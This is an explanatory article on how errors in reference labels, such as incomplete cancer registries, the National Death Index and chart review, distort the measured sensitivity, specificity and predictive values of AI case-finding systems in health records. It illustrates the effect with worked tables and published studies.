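# How imperfect reference labels distort the measured accuracy of AI case-finding in health records

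## How a case-finding system is scored against reference labels

AI case-finding is the use of software to search health records for patients who have a particular disease or have had a particular clinical event, such as a heart attack. Hospitals use it to find people who need follow-up, disease registries to find people they ought to count, and researchers to assemble the patients for a study. Research papers, including *When algorithms infer gender*, often call the task computational phenotyping. A case-finding system is the software that does the searching, usually a language model or another machine-learning model. The disease or event it should find is the target condition.

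Evaluators score a case-finding system by comparing its output with reference labels, which record a yes or no for each patient. They used to call these labels a gold standard, but Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, notes that doubts about the validity of such standards have led authors towards the more modest term "reference standard". A radiation oncology study, *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, supports these doubts. In it, a language model disagreed with the routine clinical data in 8.6% of test cases, and human reviewers disagreed with about 7.5% of the same routine data. A poor score can therefore come from a bad system, bad labels or both, and evaluators cannot tell which from the score alone.

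### From a clinical note to a flag

*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a large children's hospital in Boston that looks for patients who probably have a rare genetic disease and should be offered genome sequencing. A conventional classifier first scores each of 175,842 patients on the diagnosis codes in their records. A language model then reads up to ten clinical notes for each top candidate, with a strong preference for notes that contain words such as "genetic" or "exome". It drops patients who have already had the sequencing, checks the others against clinical criteria for testing, and produces a list of people for the hospital to contact. The notes are useful because they contain medical information that appears nowhere in the codes or laboratory fields (*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*).

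A genetic counselor then reviewed charts without knowing which group each patient came from. Of 15 patients who had been flagged by both the classifier and an older set of rules and had no sign of a later genetic workup, the counselor judged 12 worth contacting. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. The counselor also reviewed 15 patients with low scores and agreed that 14 did not need testing. Evaluators need to review both groups because a system can flag the wrong people or miss the right ones.

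### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 records, 1,000 patients truly have the target condition. A system searches all the records and flags 1,395 patients, of whom 900 have the condition and 495 do not.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) | 1,395 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 98,505 (true negatives) | 98,605 |
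| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The standard measures are all ratios of numbers in this table:

- Prevalence (π) is the share of the population that has the condition: 1,000 / 100,000 = 1%.
- Sensitivity (Se), which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags: 900 / 1,000 = 90%.
- Specificity (Sp) is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 98,505 / 99,000 = 99.5%.
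- Positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who are cases: 900 / 1,395 = 64.5%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who are not cases: 98,505 / 98,605 = 99.9%.

People often confuse sensitivity with PPV because both have the 900 true positives as the numerator. Their denominators differ, since sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the system flagged, while PPV is the share of flagged patients who are sick. Trevethan illustrates the difference with dogs: a dog is very likely to have four legs, but a four-legged animal is not very likely to be a dog.

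Plain "accuracy", the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is close to useless here, because this system gets 99.4% and a program that flagged nobody would get 99.0%.

### Why PPV falls when the condition is rare

A specificity of 99.5% sounds excellent, and yet more than a third of the flags are wrong. The reason is that the system has 99,000 chances to raise a false alarm and only 1,000 chances to find a case. In general,

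PPV = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)).

Now keep the system exactly as it is and change only how common the condition is:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 450 | 95.2% |
| 1% | 900 | 495 | 64.5% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 500 | 15.3% |

True positives fall a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, while false positives barely change, because nearly everyone in all three populations is a non-case.

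This matters for published results because evaluators often test on samples with a far higher proportion of cases than the population in which the system will be used. Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, runs a surveillance program for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can rupture. Software scans the text of radiology reports, a coordinator reviews what it flags, and confirmed patients enter a registry for scheduled ultrasounds or referral to a surgeon. The software uses keyword rules, not a language model, but the arithmetic is the same. Ryer, Salzler and colleagues (2026), in *Centralized Digital Surveillance for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Detection, Longitudinal Tracking, and Management*, tested it on 99 imaging studies and counted 64 true positives, 1 false positive, 27 true negatives and 7 false negatives, for a PPV of 98%. But 71 of the 99 studies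 were positive, whereas the prevalence of these aneurysms in recent cohorts is often between 0.5% and 1.5%.

If one report in a hundred described an aneurysm, the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (96%) would give a PPV of about 20%. That estimate is imprecise because the specificity is based on only 28 negative studies. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 82% to 99%, which would put the PPV anywhere from about 5% to nearly 50%. Ryer and colleagues say that their PPV is probably an upper bound. They also warn that their sensitivity and specificity might not hold in practice, since the test set had too many borderline reports and too few scans with no mention of an aneurysm. Textbooks treat these two measures as stable properties of a test, which is a fair approximation only when the patients used to evaluate the test resemble those it is later used on.

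The lower the PPV, the more charts staff must read to find each true case. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* evaluated an automatic trigger that flags emergency patients who return within 72 hours and are admitted. Physicians found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 21 of 191 flagged cases, a PPV of 11.0%, so they had to read about nine charts, or 45.5 minutes of review, to find each one. Whether that is too much depends on how much harm a missed case does. Cancer registries accept many false alarms to avoid missing reportable cases. SEER, the US National Cancer Institute's surveillance program, tells registry staff to search with a wider list of conditions than the list they must report.

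### Disease, diagnosis and documentation

So far "has the condition" has passed as a simple fact. In health records it can mean that the patient has the disease, that a clinician diagnosed it, or that the record documents it. These usually go together, but they can come apart, as in four invented patients and the question of whether each has had a heart attack:

| Patient | Disease | Diagnosis | Documentation |
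|---|---|---|---|
| Had a heart attack without noticing and saw no doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Had one treated at another hospital, whose records never arrived | Yes | Yes | No |
| Got the diagnosis in the emergency room, but really had an inflamed heart muscle | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has "prior heart attack" in the notes because someone pasted in another patient's history | No | No | Yes |

A system that reads the notes without error will flag the bottom two patients and not the top two. The same output is right for all four patients when scored against documentation, wrong for two when scored against diagnosis, and wrong for all four when scored against disease.

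Gaps of this kind can be large in real data. In *ICD Codes are Insufficient to Create Datasets for Machine Learning*, Whitlock, Leroy and Donovan (2024) identified heart attack patients in All of Us, a large US research program, using either billing diagnosis codes or laboratory confirmation. The codes gave 14,875 patients and laboratory confirmation gave 23,598, but only 6,531 patients were in both groups. For Valley fever, a fungal infection, the codes gave 811 patients and positive blood tests gave 619, with an overlap of 24. A system that matched one of these groups perfectly would score very poorly against the other. The laboratory group can't be assumed to be correct either, because a laboratory value can be abnormal for other reasons and a patient's tests may be in another hospital's files.

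In *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Amariglio and colleagues (2026) searched for older people who scored normally on cognitive tests but whose notes mentioned worries about memory or thinking. This condition has no standard diagnosis code, so it can only be found in the notes. One language model screened the notes, and a stronger one rechecked whatever the first flagged. Compared with human readers of the same passages, the two models together had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a PPV of 93.5% on a sample the researchers had enriched with likely positives.

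These figures count only documented concerns. Of 15,750 patients, 13.8% had one in the year before their test, and nobody knows how many others had concerns that no clinician wrote down. Documented concerns were much more common in patients with Parkinson disease and less common in patients from deprived neighborhoods. These differences may partly reflect how often people have such concerns, but Wang and colleagues think that selective recording also plays a part. If so, even a perfect reader of the notes would miss concerns more often in patients from deprived neighborhoods. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* notes that an event no one records will not be in any dataset. What gets recorded depends on the clinician's software and habits as well as on the patient.

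For these reasons, evaluators have to specify the target condition before they see any results. Otherwise they could too easily make a disappointing system look better by deciding afterwards that it was meant to detect documented disease.

### Where the labels come from, and how good they are

A disease registry is a list of people with a given condition in a population or group of hospitals. According to SEER's *Casefinding Process*, a state cancer registry aims to identify every resident with a reportable cancer diagnosis, and staff also match death records against the registry to find people it lacks. Patients in the registry get a positive label and all others get a negative one, including any patients with the condition whom the registry missed.

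Clinician-confirmed labels come from doctors who decide whether a patient has the condition, either in ordinary care or for a study. In *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026), two lung specialists decided whether each of 309 cancer patients had the disease. All 309 already had a diagnosis code for it, so the study could measure PPV well but could not measure how many patients with the disease but no code the models would miss.

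In chart review, a trained reader (an abstractor) reads the record and answers set questions about it. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored language models against a chart review of 10,659 hospital patients, and the smallest model had a mean sensitivity of 0.97 with a PPV of only 0.4. More careful studies use two abstractors. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), which covers heart registries, two certified abstractors answered every question separately, agreed on about 98% of them and discussed the rest.

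All these labels can miss true cases or mark non-cases as positive, so the label needs its own sensitivity and specificity, as the system does. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) defines reference sensitivity, *a*, as the share of true cases with a positive label and reference specificity, *b*, as the share of non-cases with a negative label.

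Suppose that *a* is 80% and *b* is 99.8% in the population of 100,000. Then 800 of the 1,000 cases have a positive label, and so do 198 of the 99,000 non-cases. The total of 998 positive labels is almost exactly the true number of cases, so a registry's total can look right even when about a fifth of the people it lists are non-cases.

The values of *a* and *b* also depend on the target condition. A cancer registry might have an *a* close to 100% for diagnosed cancer but a clearly lower one for all cancer, because it cannot list tumors that nobody has found. *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping with Internally Assessable Performance (PhIAP)* (2019) gives a pathologist's diagnosis of cancer as an example of a label that is nearly always right when positive but misses some cases. Good negative labels are harder to get because doctors screen everyone for very few conditions, and in most records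 a negative label means only that nobody recorded a positive one.

The usual calculation treats *a* and *b* as 100%. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, any disagreement between test and reference then counts as the test's error. In the example above, 200 patients have the disease and a negative label, and each one that the system correctly flags counts as a false positive.

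## How label errors change measured accuracy

Missed cases and false positives in the labels distort different scores. The size of each distortion is simple to calculate if, among patients with the same true status, the system's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. This assumption is called conditional independence. Under it, a registry that lists 70% of all true cases lists 70% of those the system flagged and 70% of those the system missed. Real data often violate this assumption because some patients are hard for everyone to classify, and errors that the system and the labels share can make scores too high. This section still begins with independent errors because that case isolates the effect of label errors.

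### The formulas

PPV is the easiest to derive. The flagged patients are a mixture of true cases, who make up a share equal to the PPV, and non-cases, who make up the rest. The reference gives a positive label to a share *a* of the true cases and to a share 1 − *b* of the non-cases. Adding the two groups gives the share of flagged patients whose label is positive:

measured PPV = a × PPV + (1 − b) × (1 − PPV).

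The same reasoning for unflagged patients and negative labels gives

measured NPV = b × NPV + (1 − a) × (1 − NPV).

Sensitivity takes one more step, because here the labels also determine the denominator. An evaluator divides by the number of patients with a positive label. That group contains some true cases (π × a of the population) and some non-cases ((1 − π) × (1 − b) of the population). The system flags a share Se of these true cases and a share 1 − Sp of these non-cases, so

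measured Se = [Se × π × a + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) × (1 − b)] / [π × a + (1 − π) × (1 − b)].

For specificity the denominator is the number of patients with a negative label:

measured Sp = [Sp × (1 − π) × b + (1 − Se) × π × (1 − a)] / [(1 − π) × b + π × (1 − a)].

These last two are hard to read at a glance. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, rearranged them to show the distortion by itself. In words, their result is that

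- measured sensitivity is too low by (the share of positive labels that are wrong) × (Se + Sp − 1), and
- measured specificity is too low by (the share of negative labels that are wrong) × (Se + Sp − 1).

Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases at the same rate. For any system with an index above 0, independent label errors lower measured sensitivity unless the labels contain no false positives, and lower measured specificity unless the labels miss no cases. The same label errors take more percentage points from a system with a higher index.

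Measured predictive values can be too high even when the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the system's. Suppose that only 10% of a system's flags are right, and that a reviewer who reads the flagged charts confirms 90% of the real cases but also wrongly confirms 5% of the others. The measured positive predictive value (PPV) is then 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%, instead of 10%. This happens when PPV is low, because the reviewer has so many false flags to confirm by mistake.

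### A registry that misses cases

In the earlier example of 100,000 records, the system flags 900 of the 1,000 true cases and has a true PPV of 64.5%. Now suppose that the evaluator scores it against a registry that lists 70% of the true cases and nobody else (*a* = 70%, *b* = 100%). The evaluator sees this table:

| | In the registry | Not in the registry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 765 | 1,395 |
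| Not flagged | 70 | 98,535 | 98,605 |
| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

Measured PPV is 630 / 1,395 = 45.2%, almost 20 points below the true PPV. The evaluator counts 765 patients as false positives, but 270 of them have the condition and are missing from the registry.

Measured sensitivity is 630 / 700 = 90%, which equals the true sensitivity. Under conditional independence, the 700 listed cases are effectively a random sample of all 1,000, so the system finds the same share of them. Apparent false positives rise by more than half, but specificity falls only from 99.5% to 99.2% because that count is divided by nearly 100,000 people. NPV rises slightly, from 99.90% to 99.93%, because 30 of the 100 cases that the system missed are also absent from the registry and now count as true negatives.

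An evaluator who reported only sensitivity and specificity would therefore see nothing wrong with this registry.

### A registry that also lists non-cases

Suppose next that the registry still lists 70% of the true cases but also lists 0.2% of the non-cases by mistake. This small error rate adds 198 people to the registry, which now has 898 entries, and the system flags 631 of those entries. Measured sensitivity falls to 631 / 898 = 70.3%.

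| | True value | Registry misses 30% of cases | Registry misses 30% of cases and lists 0.2% of non-cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 64.5% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 90.0% | 70.3% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| NPV | 99.90% | 99.93% | 99.73% |

The evaluator now believes the system missed 267 patients. Of these, 70 are real misses. The other 197 do not have the condition, and the system was right not to flag them.

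Mislabelling just 0.2% of non-cases as cases can lower measured sensitivity this much because non-cases outnumber cases 99 to 1, which is also why a specificity of 99.5% gave a disappointing PPV. As a result, 22% of the registry's 898 entries are wrong. Multiplying that 22% by the system's Youden's index of 0.895 gives the 19.7-point loss in sensitivity. Measured PPV hardly changes, because the system flags only 495 non-cases and about one of them is in the registry.

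The two kinds of label error also make each other worse. With the same 198 false entries but no missing cases, measured sensitivity would be 75.2%. Missing cases alone don't lower measured sensitivity, but when the labels also contain false entries, each missing case makes those entries a larger share of the labeled cases.

When a disease is rare, reference labels that miss true cases mainly lower measured PPV, while labels that wrongly mark patients as having the disease mainly lower measured sensitivity. An evaluator who suspects the labels are wrong should check which of these errors they contain before deciding which score to distrust.

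### What a hospital would decide

Suppose that a hospital will adopt the system only if at least half of its flags are right. The system's true PPV is 64.5%, which meets this requirement, but its measured PPV against the incomplete registry is 45.2%, so the hospital rejects it. The hospital also overestimates the workload, expecting staff to read 2.2 charts for each true case when they would really read about 1.6.

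Any registry that lists fewer than 77.5% of cases, and no non-cases, would lead to the same wrong decision about this system. A stricter hospital that required a PPV of 75% would reject even a perfect system if the registry listed 70% of cases and no non-cases, because the system's measured PPV would be 70%.

Rejection may not be the worst outcome, because the developers might respond by making the system more cautious until its measured PPV reached 50%. That would require a true PPV of about 71%, and a more cautious system usually misses more real cases, so an error in the registry would leave patients unfound.

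A low score can also reflect the system's own errors. In the example, 495 of the 765 apparent false positives are real errors, and no improvement to the registry would remove them. If the system had scored 30% against the same registry, its true PPV would have been about 43%, and the hospital would have been right to turn it down. To tell bad labels from a mediocre system, the evaluator needs estimates of *a* and *b* from another source, and can then solve the formulas for the true values. Without those estimates, a developer can't show that the labels are to blame for a low score.

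Comparisons between systems are more reliable than comparisons with a fixed threshold. If two systems are scored against the same labels and conditional independence holds for both, the one with the higher true PPV also has the higher measured PPV, provided that *a* and *b* add up to more than 100%. However, the measured gap is smaller than the true one. Against the incomplete registry, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 7.

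### How prevalence changes the distortion

Prevalence appears in the formulas for sensitivity and specificity, so labels of constant quality do different amounts of damage in different populations. Here are the same system and the same label error rates (*a* = 70%, *b* = 99.8%) at three levels of prevalence:

| Prevalence | True PPV | Measured PPV | Measured sensitivity (true: 90%) | Measured specificity (true: 99.5%) |
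|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.2% | 66.7% | 87.8% | 96.6% |
| 1% | 64.5% | 45.2% | 70.3% | 99.2% |
| 0.1% | 15.3% | 10.9% | 23.7% | 99.5% |

The system finds 90% of cases in all three settings, but someone who read these results in three separate studies would probably conclude that it finds nearly all cases in one place and hardly any in another. When evaluators have enriched a test set with cases, we already expect a lower PPV in real use. If the labels are imperfect, we can also expect a lower *measured* sensitivity, even if the system performs exactly as well as before.

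Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, radiology researchers at Emory University, studied the same effect by simulation in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (2025). They were concerned with a practice now common in radiology, in which a language model labels scans by reading the radiologists' reports. Hospitals do this because they want to check image-reading AI on more scans than anyone has time to label by hand. The language model's labeling errors count against the image-reading model.

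The researchers generated 10,000 artificial cases at prevalences of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. They varied the sensitivity and specificity of the labels from 90% to 100% in one-point steps, and ran 5,000 random trials for each combination. To isolate the effect of prevalence, they first scored a model that made no errors. At 10% prevalence, its measured sensitivity fell as low as about 53%.

In the abstract, Chavoshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute the 53% to labels with a specificity of 95%. In the results section they attribute it to a specificity of 90%, which agrees with the formula. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease, labels with perfect sensitivity and 90% specificity are positive for all 1,000 and for 900 others. A perfect model flags only the 1,000, so its measured sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,900 = 53%. With a specificity of 95% there are 450 false positive labels, and measured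 sensitivity is 1,000 / 1,450 = 69%. Lower label sensitivity doesn't explain the discrepancy, since even at 90%, the bottom of the study's range, measured sensitivity would be 67%. The abstract therefore overstates the problem considerably, although a measured sensitivity of 69% for a perfect model is still a serious error.

At 30% prevalence, the distortion was much smaller. With label sensitivity and label specificity both at 90%, the perfect model had a measured sensitivity of 79.4%, compared with the 50% that the formula gives at 10% prevalence. At 90% prevalence, measured sensitivity stayed high, but measured specificity fell to about 53% when the labels missed 10% of true cases, because there were so few non-cases that the missed cases made up nearly half of all negative labels.

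Because the simulation generated the model's errors and the labels' errors independently, its average results had to agree with the formulas, and it can't show that real errors are independent. Chavoshi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they also calculated the best score a model could get if its errors overlapped with the labels' errors as favorably as possible. For a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%, at 10% prevalence, even the best-case measured sensitivity was below the true value once label specificity dropped under 95%.

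They conclude that people who use language models to label rare findings should instruct them to prioritise specificity. This protects measured sensitivity, but the advice is incomplete for case-finding because the study did not look at predictive values. Stricter instructions usually make a labeller miss more true cases, which lowers measured PPV. For a perfect model at 10% prevalence, as before, labels with no false positives that miss 10% of cases give a measured sensitivity of 100% and a PPV of 90%. If the labels instead miss no cases but have a specificity of 95%, measured sensitivity is 69% and PPV is 100%. The better choice of labels therefore depends on whether the evaluator needs to measure sensitivity or PPV.

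### When most patients have the condition

Death among patients with advanced cancer is a real example of a condition with a prevalence of 90%. Researchers who study survival need to know which patients have died, and hospital records often don't show it. The company ConcertAI therefore combines hospital records with outside sources to build a death indicator for its cancer datasets. The usual reference for such an indicator is the National Death Index, a US government database that collects death certificates from every state. It is very good but not quite complete.

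In *Behavior of test specificity under an imperfect gold standard* (2025), Walker, Slipski and Natanzon of ConcertAI simulated how a few deaths missing from the reference affect the measured specificity of a death indicator. They gave the indicator perfect sensitivity and specificity and assumed that the reference never recorded a living person as dead. They varied the reference's sensitivity from 90% to 99% and the share of patients who had died from 50% to 98%. Measured specificity fell as the reference missed more deaths and as the share of patients who had died rose. When 98% of patients had died and the reference found 99% of the deaths, the perfect indicator had a measured specificity of less than 67%.

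Missed deaths in the reference lower measured specificity more when most patients have died. If 980 of 1,000 patients have died and 20 are alive, a reference that misses 1% of deaths wrongly lists about 10 dead patients as living, for a total of about 30. An indicator that is always correct reports those 10 as dead, so its measured specificity is 20 / 30, or 67%. If only 500 of the 1,000 had died, the reference would miss 5 deaths among 505 apparent survivors, and measured specificity would be 99%. If the reference missed 10% of deaths, measured specificity in the first group would be about 17%.

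Walker and colleagues also measured the specificity of a death indicator in real cancer datasets linked to the National Death Index, at the same levels of death prevalence, and the results closely matched the simulation. The same team later published a larger set of real data. Natanzon, Slipski and Walker (2026), in *Validation of an all-source composite mortality endpoint in the US population*, compared ConcertAI's indicator with the index for 32,358 patients in 19 groups defined by type and stage of cancer. These rows show how the scores changed with the share of patients whom the index listed as dead:

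| Patient group | Dead according to the index | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, not metastatic | 17.3% | 92.7% | 98.4% |
| Lung cancer (non-small cell), not metastatic | 46.9% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Bladder cancer, metastatic | 79.2% | 95.5% | 86.5% |
| Small cell lung cancer, metastatic | 86.8% | 95.2% | 76.0% |
| Pancreatic cancer, metastatic | 90.3% | 95.9% | 59.6% |

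Across all 19 groups, measured specificity fell as the share of deaths rose (rank correlation −0.958), while sensitivity stayed between 92.7% and 97.8%. The formulas predict this pattern when the reference misses some cases but contains no false positives. NPV also fell as the share of deaths rose, but this is weaker evidence because NPV falls with rising prevalence even when the labels are perfect.

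Natanzon and colleagues attribute the low specificities to deaths missing from the index, which is plausible. In the pancreatic group, the index listed about 104 of 1,069 patients as alive, and ConcertAI's indicator reported about 42 of those as dead. If all 42 had really died, the index missed only about 4% of the deaths in the group. The breast cancer group had more of these disputed deaths, about 120, but they hardly affected specificity because the index listed about 7,300 patients there as alive. If the index were right instead, the indicator would have wrongly declared 40% of the surviving pancreatic patients dead but fewer than 2% of the surviving breast cancer patients, which is hard to believe.

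Still, the indicator might make somewhat more real errors in sicker patients, for example if a clinic loses touch with someone who is dying and records the death too early. That would produce part of the same trend. The authors all worked for or consulted for ConcertAI, whose indicator looks better if the index is at fault, and they do not report checking the disputed patients against another source. Their data are strong evidence that the true specificity in the pancreatic group is well above 59.6%, but they don't establish how far above. Death certificates for those 42 or so patients, where they exist, would show how many had died.

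## Cases missing from disease registries

A disease registry depends on clinicians, laboratories and registry staff, and a lapse by any of them can leave out a real case. Lapses are more common for some diseases, age groups and hospitals than others, so a registry that is an excellent reference for breast cancer can be a poor one for liver cancer.

### How a case enters a registry, and how it gets lost

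Before a registry can record a patient, someone has to notice them, usually from a pathology report, a hospital discharge list or a clinician's notification. Sweden's national cancer register normally needs two notifications, one from the clinic and one from the pathology laboratory. *Registerdeklaration* (2026), a quality statement from Socialstyrelsen, the health board that runs the register, explains how both can be missing. If the clinic forgets to report and nobody took a tissue sample, the laboratory has nothing to send. Register staff then don't know that the patient exists, so they can't remind the clinic.

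Staff next decide whether the case is eligible. The Swedish register records only new primary tumors, so it leaves out recurrences. Norway's official statistics count only the first tumor of a given type in an organ or pair of organs, according to *Cancer in Norway 2025*, the annual report of the country's public health institute (FHI). A woman who later develops the same type of cancer in her other breast is therefore counted only once. These exclusions are deliberate, but an evaluator who overlooks them will mistake the resulting mismatches for errors by the AI system.

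Abstraction turns the documents into a coded record. If an evaluator selects cases by date and tumor site, an error in either can leave a registered patient off the list of cases. Missing details can have the same effect. In *Validity and timeliness of cancer diagnosis data*, England's rapid registration data gave the cancer's stage for 73% of patients, compared with 100% in the final registrations. Someone testing a system that looks for advanced cancer would lose many cases by using the rapid data.

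Hospitals then take time to submit their records. NAACCR (2021), the association of North American cancer registries, attributes delays to the need to merge reports from several institutions, first treatments that last for months, state laws and a shortage of trained staff. When Sweden first published its figures for 2023, the register listed about 80,500 malignant tumors for that year. A year later it listed nearly 83,500, about 4% more. Norway's count for 2024 grew by only 1.4% over the following year, but its count of brain and other nervous system tumors grew by 10%. An evaluator can deal with delay by scoring the system again against a later release of the registry, but that release will still omit patients who are never reported.

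The last step is linking registry entries to health records. This is easy in Norway, where everyone has a personal identification number. It is harder in France. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviewed nine studies that matched hospital data to other lists of patients, and only one could use names. Most of the others relied on combinations of details such as age, sex, place of residence and dates of care. If a match fails, a patient who is in the registry appears to be missing from it.

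### What Sweden found by tracing death certificates

Unlike most cancer registries, Sweden's has no legal authority to follow up cancers that appear on a death certificate but not in its files. Socialstyrelsen's *Register-based trace back of cancer on death certificates* (2024) estimated how many cases the register misses by checking it for every cancer that doctors had listed as a cause of death between 2005 and 2022. When a cancer wasn't there, the analysts searched the national register of hospital care and counted the cancer as unreported if a hospital had recorded a matching diagnosis before the patient died.

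The cancer register contained 76% of these cancers, another 17% appeared only in the hospital data, and 7% appeared in neither. The last column below shows the Swedish results as the share of all known cases (registered plus unreported) that the register contained.

| Patients | Unreported cases per 100 registered | Share of known cases in the register |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 2014–2022 | 4.8 | 95% |
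| Under 80 at diagnosis, 2014–2022 | 2.7 | 97% |
| 80 or older at diagnosis, 2014–2022 | 12.3 | 89% |
| Lung or brain cancer, 2018–2022 | about 10 | about 91% |
| Liver cancer, 2018–2022 | 22 | 82% |
| Pancreatic cancer, 2018–2022 | 28 | 78% |

For breast, prostate, bladder and rectal cancer, the register was missing fewer than 2 cases for every 100 registered. Socialstyrelsen attributes the difference to how doctors treat very sick people. If a scan shows an internal tumor in a frail patient and a biopsy wouldn't change the treatment, doctors usually don't do one, so the laboratory sends no notification.

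These gaps could make a good system look biased against older patients. Scored against this register, a system that made no errors would have a measured PPV of about 97% in patients under 80 but 89% in older ones, because the register misses a larger share of older patients' cases. For pancreatic cancer, the measured PPV would be 78%.

The Swedish estimates could be too low because they leave out unreported patients who are still alive, or who died without cancer on the certificate. They could also be too high, because diagnosis codes in hospital data can be wrong and nobody read the charts. Norwegian experience suggests that such false cases matter. FHI cites a study in which 90% of the cancers on death certificates were already in the Norwegian registry. Staff examined the rest and rejected 40% of those as not being new cases. The Swedish analysts' search for a matching hospital diagnosis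 would have removed some mistakes of this kind, but probably not all.

A registry can be nearly complete overall and still miss many cases of a particular disease. FHI puts the Norwegian registry's completeness at 98.5% for all cancers in 2021–2025, but at 82.5% for the central nervous system and 80.0% for the liver. In North America, NAACCR's *Summary of Data Quality Criteria and Standards* (2025) requires 90% completeness for silver certification and 95% for gold. The traditional method of measuring completeness, according to NAACCR (2021), calculates an expected number of cases from cancer death rates and the makeup of the state's population, then compares it with the number reported. Because this method compares totals, it can't identify the missing patients.

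A case-finding audit is more useful to an evaluator. According to SEER's *Casefinding Audits and Process Improvement*, auditors take a sample of hospitals and time periods, search the records from scratch, match what they find against the registry, and check whether each unmatched tumor should have been in it.

### Lung cancer recurrences that the registry lacked

Cancer recurrence is harder to register than a first diagnosis. It can happen years after treatment, and the evidence often builds up through a suspicious scan, a biopsy and a new round of therapy. Some hospital registries record it. Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence*, used such registries to test SCRIBE, a pipeline that searches the notes of patients who have had lung cancer surgery.

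SCRIBE runs on a small open-source language model. The model marks each note separately as showing recurrence, suspected recurrence or neither, and copies out the supporting text. Software then arranges these marks in a monthly timeline, which the model uses to determine whether and when the cancer came back. The main test covered 398 patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. The registries listed a recurrence for about 27% of them.

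The researchers examined all 134 false positives from two runs, one on inpatient progress notes and one on outpatient visit summaries. Some of these were recurrences that SCRIBE had dated incorrectly, so 134 is not a count of patients.

| Reviewers' verdict | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 38 | 28.4% |
| Study limitation | 32 | 23.9% |
| Registry error | 64 | 47.8% |

A computer scientist first located SCRIBE's quoted evidence in the record, and a trained analyst confirmed the findings. They classed 38 cases as clear model errors and sent the other 96 to a thoracic radiologist, who reviewed all available scans, or the full medical history if there were no scans. The radiologist had also helped define recurrence for the study and write the model's instructions.

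The abstract describes the 64 as valid events missing from the registries. The methods section gives a more cautious definition of this group: "clinically plausible recurrences absent from or incorrectly recorded in the registry". Some may also come from a difference in definitions, because Hoelzle and colleagues counted a second primary lung cancer as a recurrence, whereas registries generally treat it as a new tumor.

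The other 70 false positives, just over half, were still wrong after the review. Hoelzle and colleagues attribute 32 of them to study limitations rather than to the model. Most of these involved medical knowledge that the model's instructions didn't cover or repeated records of the same event. That distinction is useful to a developer, but those flags would still mislead a hospital that acted on them.

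The researchers then corrected the labels and scored SCRIBE again using F1, a measure that combines PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × Se / (PPV + Se) = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is high only if PPV and sensitivity are both high. On inpatient notes, F1 for identifying which patients had a recurrence rose from 72.9% to 84.6%. On outpatient summaries it rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. F1 responds strongly to this kind of correction because each false positive that becomes a true positive adds 2 to the top of the fraction and only 1 to the bottom.

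F1 also doesn't show how many flags are wrong. If sensitivity is above 90%, an F1 of 72.9% means a PPV of about 60%. Hoelzle and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95.3%, apparently against the corrected labels, which together with an F1 of 84.6% implies a PPV of about 76%. Incomplete labels explain a good part of SCRIBE's poor initial score, but about one in four flagged patients still had no recurrence. The true PPV may be lower than 76%, because the researchers didn't recheck the flags that agreed with the registry, and some of those could also have been wrong. A computer scientist and an analyst went through the records for the recurrences that SCRIBE missed, but no radiologist reviewed the scans.

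### Strokes that the clinicians didn't list

Lists that clinicians compile specially for a study can have the same problem. Corbin, Denison and colleagues (2026) tested whether New Zealand's hospital discharge codes could identify stroke patients in *Can administrative data be used for a national register*. Here the codes take the place of an AI case-finding system. The reference was REGIONS Care, a study in which clinicians at all 28 hospitals that treat acute stroke tried to record every stroke patient from May to July 2018.

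REGIONS Care had 1,719 patients and the codes identified 1,833, with 1,422 in both groups. Measured against REGIONS Care, the codes had a sensitivity of 83% and a PPV of 77%. They missed 300 listed patients and identified 414 who were not on the clinicians' list. The counts don't add up exactly because New Zealand's privacy rules require analysts to round them to multiples of three.

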